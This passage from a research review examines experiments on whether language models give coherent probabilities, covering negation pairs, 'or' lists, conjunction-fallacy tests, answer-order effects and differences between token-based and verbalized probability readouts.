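| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
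| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both answers. They also conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and judges failure almost accurately, but that conclusion assumes the correct average is 50% for both questions. The scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check this assumption against. If 43% of such ventures succeed, Sonnet's average is right for success and wrong for failure.

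As a control, the models answered 15 questions whose probability was stated or easy to calculate, such as one about applying to a programme that accepts 25% of applicants. The average score was 0.00 for every model. So the models can handle the negative question when they have a number to subtract from 100, and the incoherence appears when they have to judge the probability themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models, which are trained only to predict text, with the chat models that developers made from them by further training. The further training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It also raised the score of a small Gemma model by 53.5 points and lowered that of a Mistral model by 2.8. However, only 11% of the Mistral base model's replies were readable, and about 60% were readable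 for each of two Llama base models.

A lower score does not always mean greater coherence. Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 in the base model to −0.1 in the chat model, but Qwen3-4B went from +0.4 to −15.5. In six of the eleven pairs, the chat model's average total was further from 100 than the base model's. Since both models in a pair learned from the same text, next-word prediction alone cannot account for the chat model's totals.

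The sign of the score stayed the same under several changes to the set-up, each tested on a few models. Shorter and longer instructions did not change it. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 moved the score by less than one point, and describing the person in the scenario as "you" or "a close friend" moved it by less than two. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias lowered its average estimate by 3.6 points, which, according to Cho and Koshiyama, removed about a third of its score. Adding a sentence of good or bad news moved the estimates much more. The two versions differed by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Sonnet, but the sign of each model's score stayed the same.

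Seven models also rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, and how significant the opportunities and risks were. With the same formula, GPT-5.4 scored −37.4 on recommendations and +21.1 on significance. These ratings need not sum to 100, so the scores do not measure incoherence.

The benchmark includes two other tests, for which Cho and Koshiyama report results for five models. Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet and Opus never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A, while Haiku did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The "dose-response" test adds evidence step by step and checks whether the probability keeps moving in one direction. In English, 28% to 33% of the steps went the wrong way, and in other languages up to 47% did. Probability theory requires that "A and B" be no more probable than A, but it doesn't require the probability to keep moving in one direction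 as evidence is added, because whether another sentence makes an outcome more likely is a judgment about the world. Random variation can also reverse the order of two similar answers.

### Negated, narrower and broader claims

Freedman and Toni used claims of fact and forecasts instead of scenarios. They had GPT-4o write claims of varying plausibility, kept 517 of them, and had the model write three variants of each: a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. They checked every variant by hand. For example, one claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. A more general version would also allow the averages to be equal.

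They tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, with four methods. One asks for the probability directly, and another adds "Let's think step by step". In the third, the model writes arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those arguments, and rates the strength of each, and a fixed procedure combines the ratings. The fourth is their mixed method, which averages the likely numbers by token probability. These are the results for GPT-4o on 100 claims:

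| Method | Claim and negation miss 100% by more than 10 points | More specific claim gets a lower probability | More general claim gets a higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Step by step | 56% | 66% | 79% |
| Arguments | 61% | 62% | 82% |
| Weighted average | 58% | 76% | 83% |

Most of the other models did worse. Across all seven models, the total differed from 100% by more than 10 percentage points for 72% of claims with the direct question and 73% with step-by-step reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this happened for 94% of claims with the direct question.

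Random variation between replies is unlikely to explain failures this large. With the direct question, GPT-4o's totals missed 100% by more than 15 points for 46% of claims, even though each probability was the average of five replies. If normally distributed noise were the only cause, single replies to the same question would need a standard deviation of about 32 points. The instruction to give moderate probabilities when unsure does not explain the failures either, if the model moves both answers towards 50% by the same proportion. For example, 80% and 20% might become 70% and 30%, which still sum to 100%. Freedman and Toni report only the size of each miss, so their figures do not show whether the totals were usually too high or too low.

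The results for specific and general claims look poor, since guessing would succeed about half the time. Some of the failures are probably ties, which Freedman and Toni count as errors. The weighted average rarely produces ties, and it raised GPT-4o's success rate on specific claims from 66% to 76%. With every method, the models did better on general claims than on specific ones. A slight tendency to give any rewritten claim a higher number would produce this difference, because a general claim should get a higher probability than the original and a specific claim should get a lower one.

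### Why GPT-5 almost always satisfied the rule

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found almost no violations of complementarity. They used a survey in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions in 553 sessions, each time playing a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant.

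For each state, the probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win should sum to 1. The average deviation from 1 was 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. Each session covered three states, for 1,659 pairs in all. Since answers were whole percentages, GPT-5's deviations total only six or seven percentage points across all the pairs. People's answers are compatible with Costello and Watts's noise theory, under which the sums need to equal 1 only on average.

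GPT-5 did not satisfy complementarity simply by always answering 50%. In Ohio, for example, it gave Trump a chance about 36 points higher than Biden's, or roughly 68% to 32%. Complementarity held just as well when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed candidates in 2028, so it did not depend on GPT-5 having information about the result.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 had its earlier answers in its context. Each session began with the six questions about single states, and the context always included the last seven questions and answers. So when GPT-5 gave its number for the second candidate, its number for the first was already in the context, and it could subtract that number from 100.

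GPT-5's other errors support this explanation. In 18.8% of cases, it gave winning both of two states a higher probability than winning one of them, and in 18.7% it gave winning either state a lower probability than winning one of them. People made these errors in 58.5% and 57.5% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 would have made neither error if its answers had all come from one coherent distribution. But its answers about single states were no longer visible to it by the time most of the combined questions came up.

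Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that both errors have a common cause, because their rates had a correlation of 0.97 across sessions. They acknowledge that the low error rates could have produced this correlation. The set of states also strongly affected both rates, which would by itself make them correlate.

The experiment also differed from the others in that its questions contained no "not", because the negation of a Trump win was a Biden win, and in that GPT-5 reasoned before answering, by default at a medium level. Reasoning may not be enough to make the answers consistent when a model can't see its earlier answer, since the step-by-step instruction barely helped Freedman and Toni's models, though they were much weaker. GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, scored +10.0 when Cho and Koshiyama asked about success and failure separately. A fair test would put the Trump and Biden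 questions to GPT-5 in separate conversations.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

How a negation is worded can matter more than whether it is present. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tested 29 models on simple inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at a party and asks whether it is incorrect that Savir will probably be there. The right answer is "no". A second version replaces "incorrect" with "not correct", and the right answer is still "no".

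Average accuracy across all models was 52.3% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so at 17.5% Sonnet was usually giving the opposite of the expected answer. This would happen if the model took "Is it not correct that…?" to mean "It is correct, isn't it?", which is a normal reading in English. In that case, the low score reflects an ambiguous question more than an inability to process "not".

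Results for other wordings suggest the same thing. Accuracy was 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?", which can also be read as a request for agreement, but 56.5% for "Is it not probable that…?" and 58.4% for "Is it false that…?".

The benchmark records the first word of each reply, with random sampling switched off, rather than the probability of each answer, so an accuracy gap of 61 points does not show how far the probabilities moved. A change in the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% would reverse the answer, while a change from 95% to 55% would leave it the same.

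### Trouble with "not", a liking for "yes" and a preference for good outcomes

A pair such as "passes" and "does not pass" mixes several possible causes of incoherence. Suppose that a model adds c points to every answer because it tends to affirm whatever the question mentions. It also adds g points for a good outcome, subtracts g points for a bad one, and adds h points if the question contains "not". If its probability of a pass would otherwise be p, its answers are

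passes: p + c + g
does not pass: (100 − p) + c − g + h

and the total is 100 + 2c + h. The preference for good outcomes cancels out, and the total cannot separate c from h.

An experimenter can test whether models have trouble with "not" by comparing the probabilities they give for "does not pass" and "fails". The event and its desirability are the same, so any difference comes from the wording. None of these studies asked for probabilities in both forms. Cho and Koshiyama's results give some indirect evidence against trouble with "not" as the explanation, since the models handled "not" perfectly when they knew the probability. Across seventeen models and six languages, scores also varied far less between languages (a standard deviation of 1.5 points) than between models (7.2 points), so the English word "not" is not the main cause.

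In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, the negation is part of a word. When 19 models translated probability words into percentages, the figures for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96 on average, and those for "probable" and "improbable" to 91. In human studies, the totals were 85 and 84. All four totals are below 100, whereas most of Cho and Koshiyama's are above it. But the words need not be exact complements, because an even chance is neither likely nor unlikely.

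A tendency to say "yes" shows up even in questions without negation, if the correct answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. In the benchmark on probability words, the smallest Qwen model accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. Other models leaned towards "no", though none as heavily. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 accepted only 23% of the valid inferences and rejected 93% of the invalid ones.

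In Braun's data, five models answered 3,394 English questions in the forms "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?". The shares of "yes" for the two forms should sum to about 100%. They sum to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the four open models, which suggests that those four lean towards "yes". Braun concluded that the models lean towards "no", because they rejected a statement more often in a yes-or-no question than in a neutral choice between two labels. But for the "disagree" questions, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the models chose the second label, although "no" to those questions corresponds to the first label.

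For token probabilities, an experimenter can also change the answer options without changing the question. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, gave models tables of numbers that determined the exact probability. For one chat model, Qwen3.5-4B, the probabilities of an event and its negation always summed to more than 1, by 0.80 on average. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no", together with the identifiers that stood for them, reduced the average error to 0.44. A large part of the incoherence thus came from a preference for a position or an identifier. The method of reading out probabilities can also reverse the direction of the error. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's totals averaged 0.264 below 1 with first-token probabilities and 0.054 above 1 with verbalized ones.

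A model that states its probability as a number does not answer "yes", but it may still give a high number to whatever outcome the question names. This would explain why GPT-5.4 gave both success and failure an average above 50%. Asking about "passes" and "fails" in separate conversations would measure this tendency without using the word "not". Both of the larger Claude models had totals below 100%, so the tendency is not universal. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) also found that an older model's probabilities for an event and its reverse summed to well below 1. The total also varies with the scenario, so adding the same number of points to every answer cannot fully explain the results.

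Incoherence does not require a bias toward predicting good outcomes, because it also appears with Chen and Li's categories and Li and colleagues' labels, which are neither good nor bad. Such a bias could still contribute in other cases, if the model raises the probability of success by more than it lowers the probability of failure. To detect it, an experimenter would have to keep the event the same and change who benefits. For example, the model could estimate the chance that a café closes within a year, once when the person in the scenario owns the café and once when that person owns its only competitor. Since the facts about the café would be identical, a lower estimate in the first case would be evidence of optimism. In Cho and Koshiyama's pairs, the outcome with "not" is always the bad one, so the pairs cannot show whether the models are optimistic.

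## Experiments that describe one event by a negation or by a list of alternatives

In the three-label test by Li and colleagues, exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, so "not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event. Comparing their probabilities helps to show whether the word "not" makes the answers incoherent. "Y or Z" received a lower probability than "not X", the opposite of what support theory predicts for people. The direction of other errors depended on the readout.

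### Ten questions about each item

In 100 of the experiment's 160 items, the model labels a pair of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". These labels are often debatable. In one item, the first sentence states that routine screening will require emergency staff to feel responsible for tackling substance abuse, and the second that such screening does nothing to prevent substance abuse. Of 100 people who had labelled this item, 60 chose "contradiction", 37 "neutral" and 3 "entailment". The other 60 items are medical research questions with passages from a study, which may support "yes" or "no" or leave the answer uncertain. Li and colleagues renamed these answers "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether the label is "not no".

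Every question begins with definitions of the three labels and a statement that exactly one applies. Each label has three questions, in the forms "is X", "is not X" and "is either Y or Z", and the tenth question is which label applies. Besides the conditions on a label and its negation, coherence requires that the probabilities of the three labels sum to 1 and that the probability of "either Y or Z" equal the sum of the probabilities of Y and Z.

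Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran with its reasoning mode switched off. Jev is a "typed-decision" model from the company TypeSafe that takes a case description and a question and returns a probability instead of text. TypeSafe trained it with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions but has not published its architecture. Qwen wrote its verbalized probabilities as one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the researchers rescaled the two to sum to 1. They collected verbalized probabilities only for the "is X" and "is not X" questions.

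Several things could make one system look more coherent than it is. Answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for error, so Li and colleagues also compared the systems on pairs of questions where both systems gave X a similar probability. They repeated the comparison without the labels "not contradiction" and "not negative" because these are close to double negatives. They also used two readouts for Qwen, which shows how much the result depends on the measurement method.

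Even a coherent system produces misses if noise makes its answers vary when a question is repeated. To estimate the size of these misses, Li and colleagues put every question to Jev twice. Suppose Jev gives X and "not X" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.62 the first time, and 0.43 and 0.61 the second time. The totals are 1.02 and 1.04, which differ by 0.02. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference between two totals is typically √2 times as large as the noise in one of them, so the estimate for this pair is 0.02 / √2, or 0.014. The average over all pairs is the noise floor, which is the miss to expect from a coherent system with the same amount of noise. It was 0.013 for Jev and, on 20 repeated items, 0.006 for Qwen's first-token probabilities.

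### How far a statement and its negation missed

The 160 items give 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. In this table, "yes" means a probability above 0.5 and "no" means a probability below 0.5.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
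| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's average miss is about five times its noise floor, and averaging its two answers to each question only reduces the miss from 0.064 to 0.063. The gap between the systems also remains under the other controls. On the 253 pairs where the two systems' probabilities for X were within 0.10 of each other, Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen's first-token readout by 0.257. Without the double negatives, the misses were 0.057 and 0.385. Qwen's miss rose because it handled those labels best, missing by 0.105 on "contradiction" compared with 0.477 on "entailment".

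Qwen's pairs of verbalized probabilities were less likely than Jev's to miss a total of 1 by more than 0.1, but their average miss was larger. Most of the numbers Qwen wrote were 0.05 or 0.95, so a typical pair adds up to exactly 1, but a pair in which both answers are 0.95 adds up to 1.90.

Jev's average miss was 0.142 when its probability for X was within 0.2 of one half, but 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. For Qwen's first-token readout, the two averages were similar, at 0.296 and 0.272. In many of the cases at least 0.4 away, Qwen gave X a probability near 0 but gave "not X" a probability well below 1, which uncertainty about the right label cannot explain.

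The label with the highest "is X" probability matched the reference label for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen's first-token readout. Guessing would match about 33%, so neither system's coherence came from giving uninformative answers.

### Which question causes each gap

The average miss does not show whether the statement or its negation received the wrong probability. With three labels, averages can help to separate them. Since exactly one label applies, coherent probabilities for the three labels sum to 1, so their average is 1/3 whatever the item. The average for the three negations must be 2/3, and so must the average for the three lists. In an analysis added after the main results, Li and colleagues compared the actual averages with these values:

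| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev gives single labels 0.047 too much, negations 0.007 too much and lists 0.043 too little. Its other average gaps follow from these three numbers:

- A statement and its negation sum to 0.047 + 0.007 = 0.054 too much.
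- The three single labels sum to 3 × 0.047 = 0.141 too much, for a total of 1.14. The total was above 1 for 159 of the 160 items.
- A list receives 0.043 + 2 × 0.047 = 0.137 less than the sum of its two parts.
- A label and the list of the other two sum to only 0.047 − 0.043 = 0.004 too much.

The last result appears coherent only because two errors cancel on average. Individual totals for a label and the list of the other two were still off by 0.054. The sums also show that these gaps are related, since the excess for single labels contributes to all of them.

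Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low for every form of question, by 0.095 for single labels, 0.169 for negations and 0.232 for lists. The probabilities of the three single labels therefore summed to 0.71 on average, and to less than 1 for 132 items. The probability of a list was only 0.041 below the sum for its individual labels, because those probabilities were too low as well. The error was largest for lists, which don't contain the word "not", so difficulty handling that word cannot be its main cause.

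A bias against answering "yes" could explain much of this pattern. If it subtracted 1 from the log-odds of every answer, a label's probability would fall from 0.1 to 0.04, while its negation's would fall further, from 0.9 to 0.77, as Qwen's negations did. But a fixed bias would not explain why Qwen's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z" differed by 0.106 on average, since the two have the same underlying probability and would be lowered equally. Some of the difference may come from poor measurement, because "yes" and "no" together often had a low token probability after the list questions. When Li and colleagues kept only the readouts where this combined probability was at least 0.8, the average miss for a label and the list of the other two fell from 0.343 to 0.278.

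### Why two readouts of one model err in opposite directions

On average, Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to less than 1 when measured with first-token probabilities and to more than 1 when verbalized. The model, items and question wording were the same, and only the instruction for how to answer differed.

A bias against the word "yes" likely causes the shortfall by lowering both probabilities in a pair when they are read from the first token. When the model instead writes a number for each answer, this bias would not directly lower the number for "yes", which would explain why the shortfall disappears. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

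It does not explain why the verbalized totals are too high. That excess comes from a small number of pairs. The model gave both a label and its negation more than 0.5 in 47 pairs, and less than 0.5 in 10. If the 37 extra pairs on the high side were each about 0.7 too high, they would produce the whole average excess of 0.054.

The source of the verbalized excess depends on the items. On the sentence pairs, single labels were 0.030 too low and negations 0.056 too high. On the medical questions, both were too high, single labels by 0.072 and negations by 0.029, so most of the excess came from the single labels. The single-label errors nearly cancel when the two sets are averaged, which makes the excess seem to come mainly from negations.

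The two readouts give different numbers, so they cannot both be accurate measures of the model's credences. The size and direction of Qwen's incoherence therefore depend partly on the method of measurement. Neither readout recovered coherent credences, so the results do not show that the model has them.

### "Not X" against "Y or Z"

Both systems gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", by 0.050 for Jev and by 0.063 for Qwen's first-token readout. Support theory predicts the opposite, because naming the alternatives should make an event seem more likely. For Qwen, the difference depended on X: "Y or Z" was 0.159 below "not X" when X was "neutral", but above it when X was "affirmative".

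The design made the effect predicted by support theory unlikely, because every question began by defining all three labels, so the list introduced no neglected possibility. That could explain why the list did not raise the probability, but not why it lowered it.

The noise formula of Costello and Watts, which pulls every answer towards one half, fits part of Jev's behaviour. With d = 0.14, it predicts averages of 0.38 for single labels and 0.62 for lists, very close to the measured 0.380 and 0.624. But it also predicts 0.62 for negations, which averaged 0.674. Their later version, in which "or" statements are noisier than simple ones, allows lists and negations to differ. It still does not fit Qwen, which averaged 0.498 for negations and 0.435 for lists, because a pull towards one half would have kept the average for lists at about 0.498.

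The experiment used only one wording for each form, so the lower numbers might come from the phrase "either Y or Z" rather than from listing alternatives. Jev's answers to the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as large as the amount by which its probabilities for a statement and its negation failed to add up to 1. One earlier audit of Jev also found that negating a statement caused no larger violations than paraphrasing it.

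### Asking about the alternatives together

A single multiple-choice question avoids the problem of totals, because the probabilities of its options sum to 1 by construction, but these probabilities differ from the answers to separate questions. Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.091 on average between the yes-or-no question and the multiple-choice question. Dividing the three yes-or-no probabilities by their total did not reduce this difference, which was then 0.096. The two formats therefore differ in how the probability is divided among the labels, as well as in the total. A company cannot safely use a threshold set for one format with the other.

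Li and colleagues also sent Jev all ten questions in one request, in shuffled order. Jev's average miss for a statement and its negation was again 0.064, and its answers changed no more than when the same request was repeated. Filbry and colleagues got a different result with three chat models, which they tested on 30 forecasting scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they were asked in a single conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Google's open model Gemma-4-31B in one scenario. Jev's results suggest that, unlike a chat model, it answers each question in a request without using its answers to the others.

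### What happens with more than three alternatives

Jev's excess of 0.047 per label is small for a single question, but it accumulates. If every alternative in a partition of n receives e too much, the total is

1 + n × e.

Splitting each of three alternatives in two gives six, and the total rises from 1.14 to 1.28 if the excess per alternative stays the same. The excess may also change as the alternatives become less likely. It could be proportional to the probability, in which case further splitting would not affect the total. Or it could come from a pull towards one half, which raises small probabilities the most and makes the total 1 + (n − 2)d. All three assumptions match Jev's average total for three labels, but they soon diverge:

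| Number of alternatives | Each 14% too high | Each 0.047 too high | Pull towards one half, d = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| 24 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 4.08 |

An experiment with three labels cannot distinguish these possibilities. Qwen's first-token readout cannot have a constant error of 0.095, because the average coherent probability with 12 alternatives is 0.083, and subtracting 0.095 from it would give a negative number.

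All the lists in the experiment named two labels, so the lower probabilities for lists could come from a fixed effect of "or" or from an effect that grows with each added alternative. Describing the same event by lists of different lengths could distinguish the two. For example, a first interest-rate rise "in the first half of the year", "in the first or second quarter" and "in January, February, March, April, May or June" are the same event, described with one, two and six periods.

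None of the results for finer partitions answers this question. Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the probability of each of the four combinations of Trump and Biden wins in two states. The sum of its four probabilities differed from 1 by an average of only 0.001. People's sums differed from 1 by an average of 1.25, so many must have been above 2. But GPT-5 could see its previous seven answers, so this result does not show that its probabilities would sum to 1 if it gave each one without seeing the others.

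Matta and colleagues provide evidence from larger sets of answers. Their Qwen reasoning model stated its confidence in each of its own incompatible answers. The total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, and still by 4.13 when confidence was measured by comparing the token probabilities of "True" and "False". If every answer receives a confidence near 1, each additional answer adds almost 1 to the total, but the results are not broken down by the number of answers. The model was also judging answers it had just produced, which may raise its confidence in each one compared with a neutral list.

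Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, did vary how finely a whole is divided, but what they divided was a population. Their method repeatedly splits the population in two, for example by age and then by education, and asks a model for an estimate about each group. By the law of total probability, the estimates should reproduce the figure for the whole population when each is weighted by the group's share:

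P(A) = P(G₁) × P(A given G₁) + … + P(Gₙ) × P(A given Gₙ).

Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations in leading models. In a detailed study in which models answered as members of the described groups, estimates combined from smaller groups were often closer to human data than the model's direct estimate for the population. The researchers call this the "macro fallacy" and conclude that models contain information about groups that they do not reliably use when asked about the whole population.

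This test cannot show whether a constant overestimate adds up as groups are added, because it takes a weighted average rather than a sum. If a model overestimates a figure by 5 percentage points in every group, the average is 5 points too high whether there are two groups or sixteen. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* shows that finer division can change an estimate, and even improve it, but it does not show how the probability of an "or" sentence changes as the list grows.

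Models' estimates can also fail to add up when the quantities are not probabilities. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for the populations of US census tracts and of the smaller areas that make up each tract. After averaging three runs, the sum of the estimates for the smaller areas differed from the model's estimate for the whole tract by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. In each model's worst tract, the sum exceeded the tract estimate by 42% and 78%, respectively. These failures must have a cause other than a bias against the word "yes" or the limits of a probability scale.

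The controlled experiments on credences test "or" sentences with two alternatives and partitions whose three alternatives are judged separately. Forecasts about unions of stock-return ranges also combine several alternatives in one statement, but none of the experiments above lengthens a list while keeping the event the same.

### Repeated and reordered alternatives

A list can also repeat an alternative without adding a possibility. "France or Spain or Germany or France" is true in the same cases as "France or Spain or Germany". Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied when people and language models produce such repetitions. Suppose a student will take a philosophy course in France or Spain, or a mathematics course in Germany or France. Naming France twice then seems a natural way to summarise the options, since each mention belongs to a different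 course.

The researchers had people complete sentences of this kind. When the context linked the repeated item to two different situations, 72% of participants repeated it, compared with 28% when the context only mentioned it twice in a list without "or". Twelve older language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, mostly showed the same contrast in their most probable word. The smallest models did worse, and one of them tended to copy the most recent country.

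One explanation draws on the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern's view that "p or q" means both that at least one of the two is true and that each is possible. On this view, "either neutral or contradiction" is a stronger claim than "not entailment", because it requires both remaining labels to be possible. A model whose probabilities reflected this meaning of "or" could reasonably give the list a lower probability than the negation, as Jev and Qwen did. If this explains the gap, the gap should be largest when one of the listed labels is clearly wrong, which Li and colleagues could check in their existing data.

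Mandelkern's account gives "Germany or France" and "France or Germany" the same meaning, but the language models were less likely to repeat "France" if the context had named the second pair of countries in the opposite order. People repeated the item in 62% of cases when the order of the second pair matched and in 58% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Boguraev and colleagues traced the models' sensitivity to the order of the alternatives back to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and help copy what followed it. After "Germany or", an induction head can help copy "France" if the context already contains "Germany or France", but not if it contains "France or Germany". In Llama-2-7B, these heads attended much more strongly to the repeated country when the second pair was in the same order as the first.

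These experiments measure the probability of the next word, not the probability that the student goes to France. They show that models process equivalent lists differently, but not that repetition or order changes the probability a model gives when asked about a statement. Asking a model how likely the student is to go to "France, Spain or Germany" and to "France, Spain, Germany or France" would test this directly. It would also help to explain any effect of longer lists, since repeating "France" lengthens the list without adding a way for the statement to be true.

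## Experiments on conjunctions and the order of their parts

A model breaks the equivalence rule if it assigns different probabilities to "A and B" and "B and A". It breaks a separate rule, monotonicity, if it assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A. Suppose a model assigns 40% to A and 40% to B. It would break only monotonicity if it assigned 50% to both "A and B" and "B and A", and only equivalence if it assigned them 30% and 20%.

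### Rating "A and B" above A

In the standard example of the conjunction fallacy, from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), people read about a woman called Linda who studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Many then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller.

*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that no Bayesian model can produce the conjunction fallacy, and that the fallacy occurs only if judging one part of the conjunction interferes with judging the other. This interference could also make the order of the parts matter. Both classical and quantum models can include it, so the fallacy is not evidence of a quantum process.

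The training text of language models probably contains the Linda problem many times, so a right answer may reflect familiarity with the problem. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a rewritten version, about a woman reading in a café, in which GPT-3.5 failed to apply the conjunction rule. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) tested the effect of the name alone, using 500 problems with a worked example about either "Linda" or "Bob". For GPT-4 Turbo, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 123 problems, and 110 of these changes were in the direction expected from a bias towards "Linda". GPT-4o showed no such bias when it answered directly (14 changes in that direction and 18 in the other), but it did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22).

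A newer system shows a sharper contrast. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, the typed-decision model that Li and colleagues had asked about labels. Jev had to choose which was more probable: that a person has a certain occupation, or that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem and wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version. Costello and Watts explain the fallacy in people by random variation between close answers, but such variation cannot produce 500 errors in 500 responses.

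Imperatrice and colleagues edited the problem to make it less like the familiar version. They describe the two versions in the same terms and do not print the edited wording, so the paper does not show whether the name, the occupation, the description or something else made the difference. They also caution that the result does not establish that Jev had memorized the original.

Two of their other results count against memorization as a full explanation. Jev answered adapted versions of three well-known trick questions correctly every time, so editing a familiar question does not always make it answer incorrectly. The researchers also wrote 30 new conjunction problems, which varied in subject, language, grammatical quality and the plausibility of the added event. Jev answered eleven of them correctly in every response, although it could not have memorized them. It answered nine incorrectly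 in every response, and the other ten correctly about 28% of the time on average. Of the 15,000 responses, 53.96% were wrong. Because 20 problems gave the same result in all 500 responses, the evidence is closer to 30 observations than to 15,000.

The order of the two answer options also mattered:

| Problem and measure | Correct answer listed first | Correct answer listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Original: average probability of the correct answer | 93.60% | 86.51% |
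| Edited: average probability of the correct answer | 2.85% | 2.20% |
| 30 new problems: correct responses | 52.29% | 39.79% |

The order of the options never changed Jev's choice in the original or the edited problem, but it could change what a company does with the answer. Software that acts on probabilities above 90% and sends the rest to a human would typically act on the original problem in one order but not the other. In two of the 30 new problems, reversing the options changed accuracy from 0% to 100%.

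A fixed preference for the first option does not explain these numbers. Putting the correct answer first raised its log-odds, calculated from the averages, by about 0.8 in the original problem and by about 0.3 in the edited one. In another task, Jev chose between a programme that eliminates one risk completely and one that prevents more harm overall. It chose the latter in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first.

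The percentages for the original and edited problems are probabilities that an option is the right choice, not Jev's credences in the two statements. A system could choose the conjunction but, when asked about each statement separately, give the conjunction 20% and the single statement 30%. When shown next to "a bank teller and a feminist", the phrase "a bank teller" can also suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, the conjunction may be more likely, and choosing it is not an error.

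Experiments that compare numerical probabilities don't force a choice between two options. They have found lower rates of the fallacy, with 0% to 10% in the five models for which Cho and Koshiyama report it and 18.8% in GPT-5's election answers. The questions differ too much to attribute the gap to the format alone. Asking Jev the 30 new problems as separate yes-or-no questions would show how much of its failure comes from having to choose between two options.

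### Probes for "x and P" and "P and x"

The most direct test of how the order of the parts matters uses probes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studies whether a model's belief in a statement P persists when P is combined with other statements that the model does not reject. This requires the probability of P given another statement, x.

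The researchers used 12 open chat models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about which country a city is in, which condition a drug treats, or what a word means. Some were true and some were false. Others contained invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and they labelled these "neither".

One of their two methods uses conjunctions. A probe reads the model's activations for "x and P" and estimates nine probabilities, one for each combination of true (T), false (F) and neither (N). With the first letter standing for x and the second for P, the probability of P given x is

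(TT + NT) / (TT + TF + NT + NF).

This is how often P is true among the cases where x is not false and P is either true or false. If TT is 0.60, TF is 0.10, and NT and NF are zero, the result is 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86.

To test the effect of order, Dies and colleagues trained and calibrated a second probe on sentences of the form "P and x", then compared the two sets of conditional probabilities. The estimates changed, and so did the measure of how well each belief survives. They chart the median change in the conditional probability for each model and domain, without giving numerical values, and describe the changes as varying substantially across models and domains.

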